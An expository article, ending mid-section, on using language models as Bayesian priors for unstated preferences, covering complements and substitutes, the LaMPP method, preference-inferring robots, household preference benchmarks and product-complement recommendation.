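# Language models as a source of prior knowledge about unstated preferences

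## Items valued only together, and why behaviour may not reveal it

A left shoe is worth little to most people without the right one. This is a fact about preference structure, which is how the value of one item or amount depends on what else a person has. Anyone who chooses on another person's behalf relies on such facts. A household robot is no help if it packs only one shoe, and a program that bids at auction wastes its owner's money if it wins only half of a pair. People seldom mention these facts because everyone they talk to already knows them, and a record of their choices may not contain them either.

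Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, which contain a great deal about ordinary life, including that shoes come in pairs. Since 2023, researchers have proposed asking such a model what a person is likely to want before anyone has observed that person. The answer acts as a prior, the set of probabilities that a system assigns to hypotheses about a person before it sees that person behave. A prior matters most at a cold start, when a system must act for someone whose choices it has never seen. Most of the systems that researchers have tested estimate how much people care about single attributes, such as price or colour, and few estimate how the value of one item depends on another.

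### Complements, substitutes and thresholds

Write v(S) for a person's willingness to pay for a bundle S, that is, the most money the person would give for that set of items together. Two items L and R are complements if

v({L, R}) > v({L}) + v({R}).

Someone might pay $4 for strawberries alone, $2 for cream alone and $8 for both, which is $2 more than for the two separately. Substitutes are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. For example, two tickets to different films at the same hour may be worth $12 each but only $12 together. If a pair is worth exactly the sum, the value of each item does not depend on the other.

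Left and right shoes are a standard extreme case. *Combinatorial Auctions* (Endriss, 2008) uses them to introduce complements to students of auctions that sell several goods at once. For a person with l left shoes and r right shoes of the same model, the value is k × min(l, r), where k is the value of one pair. Three left shoes and one right shoe make one pair, so they are worth k, and a fourth left shoe adds nothing. Economists call such goods perfect complements.

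A threshold preference works the same way within a single good. The value v(x) is zero for every amount x below some level t and becomes positive at t. A traveller who needs $3 in coins for the last bus, and has no other use for coins that evening, gets nothing from $2, but with another dollar the coins are worth a ride home. The $2 and the $1 are therefore complements, even though both are coins.

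Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, condenses the comparison into one number, a double difference. For shoes it is

[v({L, R}) − v({R})] − [v({L}) − v(nothing)].

The left bracket is the value a left shoe adds for someone who already has the right shoe, and the right bracket is the value it adds for someone who has neither. The two shoes are complements if the result is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

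### Two hypotheses that fit every purchase

Suppose a shop sells a pair of shoes for $60 and a customer buys it. Here are two accounts of what the customer values.

| | Left shoe alone | Right shoe alone | Pair | Buys the pair at $60? | Buys a lone left shoe at $30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | $40 | $40 | $80 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis B | $0 | $0 | $80 | Yes | No |

Hypothesis A is absurd as a description of most people, but the purchase gives no evidence against it. Both hypotheses fit one formula. Let l equal 1 if the customer has the left shoe and 0 otherwise, define r the same way for the right shoe, and let the value be a·l + b·r + g·l·r. Under A, a and b are each 40 and g is 0. Under B, a and b are each 0 and g is 80. A customer who pays $60 for a pair reveals only that a + b + g is at least 60. By varying the price of the pair for years, the shop could learn that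 the sum is 80, but not how it divides among a, b and g.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a proof. Call the observed purchases D. Then

P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) / [P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | B) × P(B)].

P(A) is the prior, P(A | D) is the posterior, meaning the probability after the observed behaviour has entered the calculation, and P(D | A) is the probability of seeing that behaviour if A is true. Dividing the formula for A by the matching one for B gives a simpler version:

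posterior odds = prior odds × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

Real customers do not always buy when the price suits them, so suppose they buy with probability q, which depends only on how far the pair's value exceeds its price. The excess is $20 under both hypotheses, so q is the same under both. After n purchases the likelihood ratio is qⁿ / qⁿ, which is 1. Refusals also leave the ratio at 1, because each has probability 1 − q under both hypotheses. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds however many purchases the system observes. If it started with a probability of 2 percent for A, it still has 2 percent after ten thousand purchases.

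Offering a single shoe can distinguish A from B. If the shop sells a left shoe for $30 and no right shoe is available, the customer gains $10 by accepting under A, but gets nothing for the money under B. Allowing for some error, say an A customer accepts 90 percent of the time and a B customer 2 percent. A system that starts at even odds then lowers its probability of A to about 9 percent after a refusal. The test doesn't work if the shop also sells right shoes for $30, because a B customer will then buy one of each.

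Shops rarely run this test. Nearly all customers fit hypothesis B, so a shop would sell few single shoes. Shops therefore sell only pairs, and their sales records contain no offers of single shoes. The stronger and more widespread a complementarity is, the less likely market data are to contain evidence of it.

The dollar amounts in this example matter because choices alone may not reveal whether items are worth more together. *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) studies records of which bundle a consumer picked from those within reach. It proves that if any utility function can explain such a record, so can one with complementarities (formally, supermodularity), in which items add more value together than alone. This is because such choices reveal only a ranking. Someone who prefers a pair of shoes to a single shoe, and a single shoe to nothing, could have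 utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, which make the pair worth less than the sum of its parts, or 5, 1 and 0, which make it worth more. Both sets of numbers lead to the same choices. Comparing a bundle with the sum of its parts is therefore meaningful only on a fixed scale. Money provides one if a dollar is worth about as much to the person whichever bundle they end up with, but the choices themselves do not establish that assumption. Assumptions of this sort can also restore testability. The paper shows that complementarity and diminishing returns together rule out some records, although neither does so alone.

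Different motives can produce the same behaviour outside shopping too. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a related argument about decisions in which a person has no preference between the options. Several accounts of the person's values fit the same behaviour, so a system trained on that behaviour cannot recover the values.

### What a language model could supply

When the data do not change the odds between A and B, the estimate depends on the prior. An uninformed prior, one that favours no preference over its opposite, gives A and B half the probability each. A system with this prior values a lone left shoe at $20 on average (half of $40), and no number of pair purchases will correct it. If a language model, asked how people value single shoes, instead gives A a probability of 2 percent, the estimate falls to 80 cents. A prior obtained in this way is called a language-model prior,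 and all of the improvement in this example comes from it. Any error would also come from it. If the customer is one of the few people who do want a single shoe, the estimate stays wrong until someone makes an offer that can reveal this. Even then, several contrary purchases may not be enough to overcome a confident prior.

A language model can help describe someone's preferences by proposing features, weights and interactions. Features are the attributes that matter, such as a shoe's size, its material and which foot it fits. Weights are how much those attributes matter, such as how many more dollars leather is worth than canvas. Interactions are rules such as a left shoe needing a right one. In the formula above, the variables l and r are features, a and b are weights, and g is an interaction.

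Research on choice models offers an example of each. For features, *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) reports experiments in which language models proposed specifications for a multinomial logit, a standard formula that converts weighted attributes into the probability of choosing each option. The best-fitting proposal came from DeepSeek V3.2 when it was given limited information. Its log-likelihood was −956.68, against −970.47 for the same model's proposal under full information and a plain prompt (values nearer zero indicate a better fit). Extra terms tend to raise a log-likelihood, so the gap is modest evidence. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the weights as well, only GPT-o3 did so correctly, by writing and running its own code. The others misestimated their own specifications or returned invented results.

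*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proposes estimating weights from the probabilities a language model assigns to each product when it chooses among them, as well as from the product it picks. Those probabilities carry information about how strongly price affects the choice. The study tests whether using them gives better estimates of demand than using the picks alone. Its benchmark is the language model's own choices, so a good score means that the method extracts information from the model efficiently. It doesn't show whether the model's sensitivity to price resembles that of human shoppers.

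Work on interactions between items is rarer. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which researchers feed text and image features from pretrained models into a demand model to infer which products shoppers treat as substitutes. This comes closer to modelling the structure of preferences, but such demand models usually assume that each consumer picks a single product. As Gentzkow points out, that assumption makes all goods substitutes, so the model could not represent a left and a right shoe that are valued only as a pair.

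A system can get features and weights right and still miss how items depend on each other. If it gives left and right shoes a weight of $40 each, as in hypothesis A, it predicts every purchase of a pair correctly. Accuracy on recorded choices is therefore weak evidence that a system has captured the dependence.

### Bought together, or liked by the same people

The shoe example assumes that people buy the two items only as a pair. Most goods can be bought separately, which raises a different difficulty. Suppose 50 out of 100 shoppers have a baby. Each parent decides independently whether to buy diapers and whether to buy baby formula, with probability 0.8 for each, and the other shoppers buy neither. On average, 40 people buy diapers, 40 buy formula and 32 buy both. If the two purchases were unrelated across the whole group, only 16 would buy both. The goods are bought together twice as often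 as they would be by chance, even though neither makes the other more valuable.

Some economists nevertheless use correlation as a working test, treating two products as complements whenever their purchases are positively correlated. Iaria and Wang explain that this rule is appealing because the textbook test requires knowing how demand responds to prices, which researchers must infer from models that are notoriously hard to estimate. The rule fails for the imaginary parents. It may also fail for organic food. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) observes that shoppers may fill a basket with organic goods simply because they like organic goods.

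Gentzkow shows why more data of the same kind would not help. For two goods, the only independent quantities a survey of purchases yields are the shares of people who buy only the first, only the second, or both. His simplest model has five unknowns: the average value of each good, the sensitivity to price, the interaction between the goods, and the correlation between people's tastes for them. A strong interaction and a strong correlation would explain a large share of joint buyers equally well.

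Gentzkow studied the *Washington Post* and its website, using a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area from 2000 to 2003. People who read one edition tended to read the other. In a model that ignored unobserved differences in taste, the two editions were strong complements, and the website appeared to add $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits. When Gentzkow accounted for some people liking news more than others, he found that the editions were substitutes and that closing the website would have brought the print edition about 27,000 more readers a day.

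Two kinds of information made that possible. The website was free, so Gentzkow had no online price to use, but he knew which respondents had internet access at work or a fast connection at home. Either makes the online edition more attractive without changing the print edition. If the editions were complements, people with better access should also read more print. He also knew what respondents had read over the past day and the past five weekdays. A reader for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others, while a keen reader who treats them as substitutes is more likely to alternate.

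Supermarket prices change all the time, unlike the newspaper's. Suppose the shoes are priced separately, at $45 for the left and $15 for the right. An A customer, who values each at $40, buys only the right shoe. A B customer buys both, because the pair costs $60 and is worth $80 to them. If the left shoe's price rises to $70, the A customer still buys the right shoe, but the B customer buys nothing, because the pair now costs $85. Under B, the higher price for the left shoe eliminates demand for the right one. Economists define complements by this response, and Gentzkow proves that in his two-good model it agrees with the sign of the double difference.

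Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017), in *SHOPPER*, applied the idea to whole supermarket baskets. Their model has a customer pick items one at a time until checkout. At each step the utility of an item is a sum:

popularity + customer's taste − price effect + seasonal effect + interaction with the basket.

The taste term accounts for parents who buy both diapers and formula. The interaction term depends on what is already in the basket, so taco shells can raise the utility of taco seasoning. The model learns lists of numbers for each item from the purchases and computes the interaction from those lists, so it doesn't have to estimate every pair of items separately.

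Another component, which Ruiz and colleagues call thinking ahead, has the customer consider the best next item before choosing the current one. They tested it on artificial data from 100 customers making 1,000 trips each. Half were new parents, who decided on coffee and diapers independently, and half were students, who did the same with ramen and candy. Everyone also bought either hot dogs with buns or taco shells with seasoning, never half of a set. On a trip when taco shells were expensive, the model without thinking ahead gave taco seasoning a 17 percent chance of being the customer's first pick, about the same as hot dog buns. With thinking ahead, the figure fell to 6 percent, as it should, because these customers have no use for seasoning without shells.

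The real data came from a large grocery store: 570,878 baskets and nearly 6 million purchases, by 3,206 customers over 97 weeks, with 5,590 different items. The researchers also needed to follow the same customers from trip to trip, to know the price of each item on each trip, and to have prices that changed often for reasons other than demand. Shops may discount candy around Halloween, for example, just when people want it most. The model therefore includes an effect for each calendar week, on the assumption that this separates the effect of price from seasonal changes in demand. In a study of business practices, *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) had set out the general condition that complementarity is testable if researchers observe outside influences that are unrelated to the unobserved benefits of each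 practice.

As expected, prices improved the predictions for purchases made at more than 15 percent above or below an item's monthly average price. On these purchases, the full model reached an average log-likelihood of −4.64, compared with −4.82 for a version without prices and seasons. The two versions performed almost equally well across all test purchases. The full model also paired individual items, such as hot dog buns with frankfurters and soft-taco tortillas with taco seasoning.

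That list of pairs deserves some caution. To save computing time, Ruiz and colleagues fitted the item-level model without its thinking-ahead component, which their own simulation relied on to separate complements from correlated tastes. A pack of disposable forks, for example, is among the closest partners of a bottle of mustard. A barbecue would explain that pairing even if neither item made the other more valuable, and the researchers list the different needs behind one shopping trip as something for future models to capture. Substitutes were harder to find because most pairs of items seldom share a basket anyway, so it is difficult to notice when a pair appears together even less often. The model also handles only interactions between two items at a time. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because C items can form 2^C possible baskets, which is more than a million for a store with 20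 products. However, it means the model cannot represent a set of three parts that is useless until complete.

In the grocery model of Ruiz and colleagues, the priors on the interaction terms centre on zero and favour neither complements nor substitutes, so the model had to learn from purchases that buns go with frankfurters. A language model could probably have supplied that fact before any purchases were observed. Purchases would not have been enough to show that left and right shoes go together, because the two are sold as a pair and their prices never vary separately.

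## Robots that ask a language model what a person cares about

*LaMPP* (Language Models as Probabilistic Priors), by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), described an early general method for using a language model's verbal answers in programs that work with probabilities, such as those that label photographs or steer robots. The method turns the answers into a prior and combines it with observations by Bayes' rule. The paper dealt with scenes, such as which objects a room contains, rather than preferences. Belinda Li, one of its authors, then worked on a robot that asks a language model what its user cares about.

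### A prior for the contents of a room

LaMPP has four steps. The first is to choose a model of the observations. For photographs of rooms, the researchers used RedNet, an existing image model that gives each region of a picture a probability for every possible label. The second is to design the label space, the set of unknowns the system will reason about. The researchers added the type of room, because it explains why bathtubs and shower curtains tend to appear together.

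In the third step, the system scores the possibilities with the language model GPT-3. For example, it gives GPT-3 a prompt stating that a bathroom has a shower curtain, then compares the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word. It also uses prompts to check whether one object looks like another, since image models confuse objects that look alike. In the fourth step, inference, the system combines the scores with RedNet's probabilities and picks the most probable label for each region, taking into account every type of room the picture might show.

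As an invented example of the last step, suppose the image evidence favours a window curtain over a shower curtain by 3 to 1, but GPT-3's answers make a shower curtain nine times as plausible as a window curtain in a bathroom. The posterior odds are then 3 to 1 for the shower curtain. If a clearer picture favoured the window curtain by 50 to 1, the label would remain "window curtain" despite the prior.

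Li and colleagues scored each method by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones. They divided the area the two regions share by the area they cover together, and averaged the result over 37 types of object. RedNet scored 47.8 out of 100 on its own and 48.3 with the prior. On its own, RedNet had labelled almost every shower curtain as a window curtain. The prior raised the score for shower curtains by 18.9 points, which adds half a point to the overall average, about as much as the whole gain.

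The researchers also tried a version without the probabilistic inference, which they call model chaining. GPT-3 received RedNet's labels as text and chose the final labels itself. The score fell to 37.5. This version also corrected many shower curtain labels, but it introduced errors in far more types of object, and the score for toilets fell by 37.2 points. GPT-3 received no information about RedNet's confidence. Whether RedNet's odds for "curtain" were 3 to 1 or 50 to 1, the input was just the word "curtain". GPT-3's background knowledge therefore helped when the system combined it with the evidence, but hurt when GPT-3's guess replaced that calculation. A system that guesses preferences can likewise combine a language model's background knowledge with evidence about the person or rely on the model's guess instead.

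Model chaining did better in a second experiment, in which a simulated robot searched houses for objects such as televisions. Averaged over object types, the original robot succeeded in 52.7 percent of searches, compared with 61.2 percent for model chaining and 66.5 percent for LaMPP. When every search counted equally, model chaining and LaMPP scored almost the same, at 65.3 and 65.9 percent. Here GPT-3 determined only the order in which the chaining robot visited rooms, and the robot's own vision system still determined when it had found the object, so chaining discarded less of the evidence. With a prior that treated all room types as equally likely, the success rate was 52.1 percent, which suggests that the improvement came from GPT-3's knowledge and not from the new search procedure.

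GPT-3 was less helpful for predicting the order in which people do things. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues used it to predict which step follows which in instructional videos, for example on making pancakes. They multiplied GPT-3's probabilities by 10 and, in effect, added them to the number of times each step followed another in the training videos. Its predictions therefore mattered most where examples were scarce. Even when the system had no examples of the order, adding GPT-3's probabilities raised the share of true steps it recovered only from 44.4 to 45.7 percent. GPT-3 tended to give the steps in the order the prompt listed them, and the researchers tried more than 20 prompts without finding one that worked well.

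The image model does not represent preference structure, even by analogy. Its objects depend on each other only through the room, just as diapers and baby formula in the earlier example sold together only because some shoppers had a baby. The model can predict that a nightstand will be near a bed, but it cannot represent that having one makes the other more valuable.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies the same division of work to preferences instead of objects. A language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers and estimates how the agent would act under each one. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis when the agent walks towards one restaurant or another.

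### Explaining a change in behaviour

People who teach a robot by demonstration leave many of their reasons unsaid. Suppose someone tells a robot to throw away a can and guides it to the bin. In one demonstration the person steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor, and in another they steer it around a drill. The instruction is the same both times and mentions neither object. A robot that only copies movements may learn to avoid the drill without learning to avoid a laptop.

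Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, treat such a change as a sign of an unstated preference. Their system looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the movements differ by more than a set distance and the instruction does not account for the difference. To check whether the instruction accounts for it, the system uses an earlier method, language-guided abstraction, which asks a language model which features of a scene matter for the instruction. The system then removes all other features. If the two scenes now look identical, the instruction cannot explain why the person behaved differently.

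It then sends GPT-4 a list of the features that the scenes share and a list of those that differ, along with the fact that the person moved differently. GPT-4 returns several possible preferences, such as avoiding electronics, each with a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1. The inferred preference is the one with the highest score:

θ̂ = argmax P(θᵢ | s, s′, ℓ, Δ = 1).

Here θᵢ is a candidate preference, s and s′ are the two scenes, ℓ is the instruction, and argmax means the candidate that makes the probability largest.

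The robot asks the person instead when the scores are too evenly spread. It measures the spread by entropy,

H = −Σ P(θᵢ) log P(θᵢ),

and accepts GPT-4's best guess only if H is below 1.0. Two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fall below the threshold, so the robot goes ahead. Four candidates with 0.25 each exceed it, so the robot asks the person to describe the preference in words.

Given a preference, the system prompts GPT-4 to identify which types and colours of object are relevant to it. The system then hides everything else in the image and trains the robot to imitate the demonstrations using what remains. As a result, one demonstration with a drill can affect what the robot does near a laptop.

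The method uses GPT-4's knowledge only after the person's behaviour has changed. The formula conditions on Δ = 1, so GPT-4's output is strictly a posterior, and GPT-4 produces it in one step, without a separate prior or calculating how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. In that respect the method is closer to model chaining than to LaMPP. It cannot help at a cold start, because a person who has not yet acted has shown no behaviour to explain. Nor would it discover that a left shoe needs a right one by watching someone who always handles shoes in pairs, since that person's behaviour never changes.

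GPT-4 also has little evidence to work from. The prompt indicates that the movements differed but not how, so someone who steers towards a hot stove and someone who steers away from it would produce the same prompt. GPT-4 has to infer from common sense that people avoid hot stoves. A wrong inference would not necessarily ruin the result, because the robot still learns its movements from the demonstrations, and GPT-4 mainly determines which objects the robot can see. Peng and colleagues list the missing detail about movement as a limitation.

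### What the robot experiments found

The first tests used a simulated robot arm and nine hidden preferences, three for each of three tasks. When the robot picked up an object, the imagined user wanted it to choose a ripe tomato, a container for food or a bowl suited to dry cereal. When it put something down, the user wanted it to avoid electronics, use a stable surface or match the container to its contents. When it swept, the user wanted it to steer around objects that were hot, sharp or liable to be swept away. Each preference came with 20 demonstrations, half of which included the relevant feature. The tests included objects missing from the demonstrations, such as tomatoes of a different shade of red.

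The new method tended to do better than both plain imitation and language-guided abstraction without preferences, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Each trained robot faced only five test scenes, and Peng and colleagues suggest that more trials may be needed. They also chose preferences they assumed most users share. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-4 could find the conventional explanation for a change in behaviour, but could not show what happens when that explanation is wrong.

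The next preferences were more personal, such as a favourite food, a preferred dish to serve it on and a particular kind of object to avoid. GPT-4's confidence scores were more evenly spread for these than for the first nine (t(10) = −3.49, p = 0.005), as the rule for asking requires. The researchers chose the threshold of 1.0 based on this comparison, so it is not yet known how well it would work on new tasks.

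In a study, twelve people aged 18 to 29 then both described their preferences in their own words and corrected a list of features that the language model had judged relevant. They rated each task on seven-point scales, and found describing preferences less demanding mentally (t(11) = −2.46) and physically (t(11) = −2.54), both with p < 0.05. The differences were larger for feeling rushed (t(11) = −7.40), frustration (t(11) = −8.48) and effort (t(11) = −8.99), all with p < 0.001. Ratings of how well the task had gone did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsurprising that people prefer writing a sentence to editing a list.

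The version of the robot that asked participants about their preferences also did significantly better than language-guided abstraction without preferences (p < 0.05), judged against the features that participants had selected by hand. The researchers call that method the strongest competitor, although another competitor let GPT-4 guess the preference without asking. For personal preferences, an unaided guess therefore seems to have been no better than ignoring preferences.

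Peng and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After demonstrations in which a person guided it around a drill but across a shirt, the robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. It also learned to use a recycling bin when there was one and an ordinary bin otherwise. Most failures occurred because the vision software found an object but described it badly. The researchers demonstrated these two tasks but do not report a success rate for either.

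Most of the preferences in these experiments concern a single attribute of an object, such as being hot, sharp or electronic. The recycling example is conditional, but it amounts to ranking one bin above another. None of these preferences makes the value of one item depend on having another.

### Guesses with and without a person's behaviour

LaMPP and the Spot experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what newer models can guess, and a 2026 revision covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its simulated household benchmark contains 290 preferences. Some concern where things go, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and others concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. A model reads an instruction that leaves the preference open and must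 choose the right one from a list, either with no information about the user or after three demonstrations of the user's past behaviour.

| Model | Placement, no demonstrations | Placement, three demonstrations | Ordering, no demonstrations | Ordering, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 92.5% | 18.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | 89.9% | 18.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 73.0% | 6.3% | 67.2% |
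| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 31.9% | 63.3% | 14.3% | 52.1% |

Without demonstrations, GPT-5.5 is right about placement four times out of five and about ordering less than one time in five. Newer models have not closed that gap. GPT-4.1, an older model that Xu and colleagues had tested before, scored 75.3 percent on placement and 14.1 percent on ordering under the same conditions. The gap probably exists because households follow a convention when choosing where to keep milk, but often not when choosing whether to tidy or cook first. Three demonstrations raise GPT-5.5's ordering score by almost 60 points, so its errors come more from a lack of information about the user than from an inability to reason about order.

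An ordering preference relates two tasks, so it is a little closer to preference structure than a rule about where fruit belongs, but it still doesn't specify how much one item is worth without another. The low score also doesn't show that models are bad at guessing relations in general, since a strong convention governs pairs of shoes but not the order of chores.

The 82 percent also needs careful interpretation, because the users are synthetic and the researchers drew their preferences from a prepared set. That set includes keeping fruit on the bed, which common sense would not predict, so the models may have reached some correct answers by using clues in the instruction and the scene to narrow the list. Apart from the video row for Gemini, the first three rows of results also come from text, with accurate written descriptions of every scene and action. A robot in a real kitchen would have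 to recognise these through a camera, and Gemini's scores from video are much lower.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far the robot's plan was from the correct one by counting the actions that would have to be added, removed or replaced. On placement tasks, which take about 16 actions, GPT-5.5's plans were off by an average of 6.1 actions when it planned directly from demonstrations. The error fell to 2.4 when the model first stated the preference it had inferred. It fell to 0.1 when the researchers told the model the right preference, so nearly all of the remaining difficulty was in working out what the user wanted.

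Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, also found that language models predicted a user's preferences better after a conversation with the user. They used three sets of household decisions in which several actions would satisfy a request but only one suited the user. Models that knew nothing about the user chose that action in 50.3, 28.0 and 30.8 percent of cases. After a short conversation, which the system condensed into written rules, they chose it in 83.3, 47.8 and 67.1 percent. The researchers deliberately base the questions on how the available actions differ, not on the model's assumptions about what users like.

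Common sense may be a limited guide because it accounts for only part of how people arrange their homes. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four factors: practical use of space, convenience given a person's habits, keeping related things together, and whether a place seems appropriate by common sense. A language model can infer a good deal about the last two without information about the person, but it can't infer individual habits, such as taking vitamins at a desk.

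Some robots nevertheless act only on the model's general guess about what people care about. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a vacuum cleaner in a living room sends camera images to GPT-4o, which weighs cleanliness against respect for the people present and decides whether to start. The researchers judged its reasoning successful overall. A wrong guess does little harm in this case because an unwanted vacuum cleaner is easy to switch off.

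### Learning a household's own pairings

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes a tidying system, APOLLO, that reverses the usual order. It first trains a small model on how one person has arranged one space, then queries a language model only when the small model's two most probable locations for an object are nearly tied. On arrangements by 72 users, the small model alone put 59 percent of objects in the right place, the same as a language-model method that was also given the user's past arrangements. APOLLO's combination of the two models placed 61 percent correctly, a modest gain, and sent 23 percent of objects to the language model.

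APOLLO's small model also represents something that the other robots in this section mostly leave out. Its score for putting an object on a shelf is, in words,

fit with the shelf + fit with the objects already there + fit with the rest of the room + the shelf's general popularity.

The second term resembles the basket term in the grocery model of Ruiz and colleagues in that it captures dependence between items, but it concerns where they belong rather than what they are worth together. For example, a mug can score higher on a shelf that already holds a teapot. The small model learns this only from the user's arrangements and starts afresh for each person and each space, so it has no basis for predicting that someone will put mugs beside teapots until its data include an example from that person.

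## Guessing which products belong together

Shops have tested which products go together far more directly than robotics researchers have. A shop that offers a case to someone who has just bought a phone needs to know that the two go together, and researchers can check such guesses against people's judgement. Most of the tests used products from Amazon and ASKUL, a Japanese seller of office and household supplies.

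### Labels from shopping records

Shops first looked for complements by counting which products people viewed and bought. In *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products*, McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec (2015) gathered 237 million links between 9 million Amazon products. They treated two products as substitutes if people who viewed one also viewed the other, or viewed one and eventually bought the other. They treated two products as complements if people who bought one also bought the other, or often bought both at once. This assumes that shoppers look at several alternatives, buy one, and add whatever goes with it.

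The researchers then trained a system, Sceptre, to predict these links from text, mainly customer reviews. Given a hiking boot, Sceptre lists other boots as substitutes and thick socks and shoe polish as complements. It first predicts whether two products are related and then the direction of the link, because a laptop owner may want a spare battery, but someone buying a battery seldom needs a laptop. It can also handle a product that has no reviews yet, as long as it has a description. So text could already substitute for missing behavioural data in 2015, although Sceptre still learned what counts as a complement from shopping records.

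*Extracting Complements and Substitutes* (2021), written partly at the supermarket chain Tesco, uses much the same idea, describing complements as products that people tend to buy together. The earlier example of diapers and baby formula shows one weakness of this rule, and real shopping records show others. Customers put several dresses or several kinds of chocolate in one order, although these are varieties of the same thing. Popular products are bought with almost everything. Products that sell rarely have noisy co-purchase counts, as McAuley and colleagues acknowledge.

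In *Is it really complementary?*, Sugahara, Yamasaki and Okamoto (2024) checked such labels against human judgement. For each of a set of ASKUL products, they ranked possible partners by how often customers bought the two together. The top-ranked partner was a real complement less than half the time. Sceptre and P-Companion, a later system used at Amazon, were trained on the labels but did no better than the raw counts, and sometimes did worse. A small model trained on product information and a limited set of human judgements ranked partners better than the counts did, and combining that model with the counts worked best. The counts are therefore useful, but other information is needed to separate real complements from accidental pairings.

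### Complements as products with different jobs

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of public tests of search systems, with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (Alvarez, Kallumadi and colleagues, 2026) defines substitutes and complements by function. Substitutes do the same job, like two models of television. Complements work together by doing different jobs, like a television and a games console. It doesn't matter who bought what or when, so a case still complements a phone even if most people buy it a month later.

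The definition doesn't address compatibility, since cases go with phones in general but an Android case won't fit an iPhone. It also doesn't address whether a particular shopper likes the product.

Yamasaki, Sugahara and colleagues (2025) divide complements more finely in *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation*. They worked with staff from online shops to define nine relations between products, six of which are kinds of complement. Here are the main kinds and what each implies about value.

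| Relation | Example | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| One refills the other | Correction tape dispenser and refill | The refill is worth more to someone who has the dispenser |
| Neither works alone | Insert cup and its holder | Each is worth about nothing alone |
| One works alone, but better with the other | Broom and dustpan | The broom has some value alone and more with the dustpan |
| Both are more useful together | Sponge and bleach | Each has some value alone and more with the other |

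Of all this work, the second row comes closest to the left shoe example. In that example, sales records could reveal only that a + b + g is 80. If a language model correctly reports that neither shoe is useful alone, then a and b are about zero, and combining this with the sales records puts g at about 80. A report that the shoes are "more useful together" would establish only that g is positive.

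Defining substitutes by function can misclassify products that are needed together, though. Two walkie-talkies do the same job, as arguably do a left and a right shoe, but one is of little use without the other. The annotators in this study considered the relations in a fixed order, starting with "same function and usage", so an annotator could label a pair of walkie-talkies as substitutes before reaching the option for things that are useless apart.

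Eighteen students and university staff labelled 2,800 pairs of stationery and kitchen products, with three people judging each pair. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They scored it with F1, which reaches 1 when a model finds every case of a relation with no false alarms, and averaged the scores for complements, substitutes and unrelated pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.729 when it chose directly among those three categories, and 0.849 when it chose among the detailed relations and the researchers merged its answers into the same three. For complements alone, the score rose from 0.691 to 0.797. The model and the products were the same both times, so some of its errors in the first test came from the vague question rather than a lack of knowledge.

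GPT-4o-mini was stricter than the annotators. It tended to call a pair unrelated if people only use the two things in the same setting, such as disposable chopsticks and soup cups. The annotators agreed only weakly about which pairs are more useful together, so there may be no right answer. The scores also group all six kinds of complement together, so they don't measure how well the model tells a pair like a cup and holder from a pair like a broom and dustpan, the distinction that would have settled the shoe example.

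A smaller language model, ModernBERT, scored 0.911 after training on the human labels, higher than GPT-4o-mini scored without training. But labels of this kind may not carry over to other products. In *Knowledge-Augmented Relation Learning for Complementary Recommendation with Large Language Models*, Yamasaki, Sugahara and Okamoto (2025) trained a simpler classifier on the same labels and tested it on 2,790 pairs from 366 narrow product categories. It scored only 0.44, compared with about 0.82 for the same type of classifier on familiar kinds of pair.

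They then took the pairs with the classifier's least certain predictions and had GPT-4o-mini label each one three times. They kept a label only if all three answers matched, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process for 20 rounds. This raised the score on the unfamiliar pairs by up to 37 percent. The gain on the familiar pairs was at most half a percent, and further rounds made the classifier slightly worse. GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge helped mainly where the classifier had no relevant examples, which is roughly how one would expect a prior to behave.

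### CCGen: five things to buy with a camera

The systems so far judge a pair of products that someone has already put together. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *CCGen*, set the harder task of naming the products that belong with a given one. Given "digital cameras", their system should produce a ranked list such as camera lenses, batteries, camera cases, memory cards and battery chargers. Both the input and the output are types of product, not particular models.

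The researchers started with about 7,000 product types and used Amazon purchase histories to find the five types that customers most often bought with each one. They turned each list into a line of text, such as one beginning "Digital Cameras are purchased with", and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to complete such lines.

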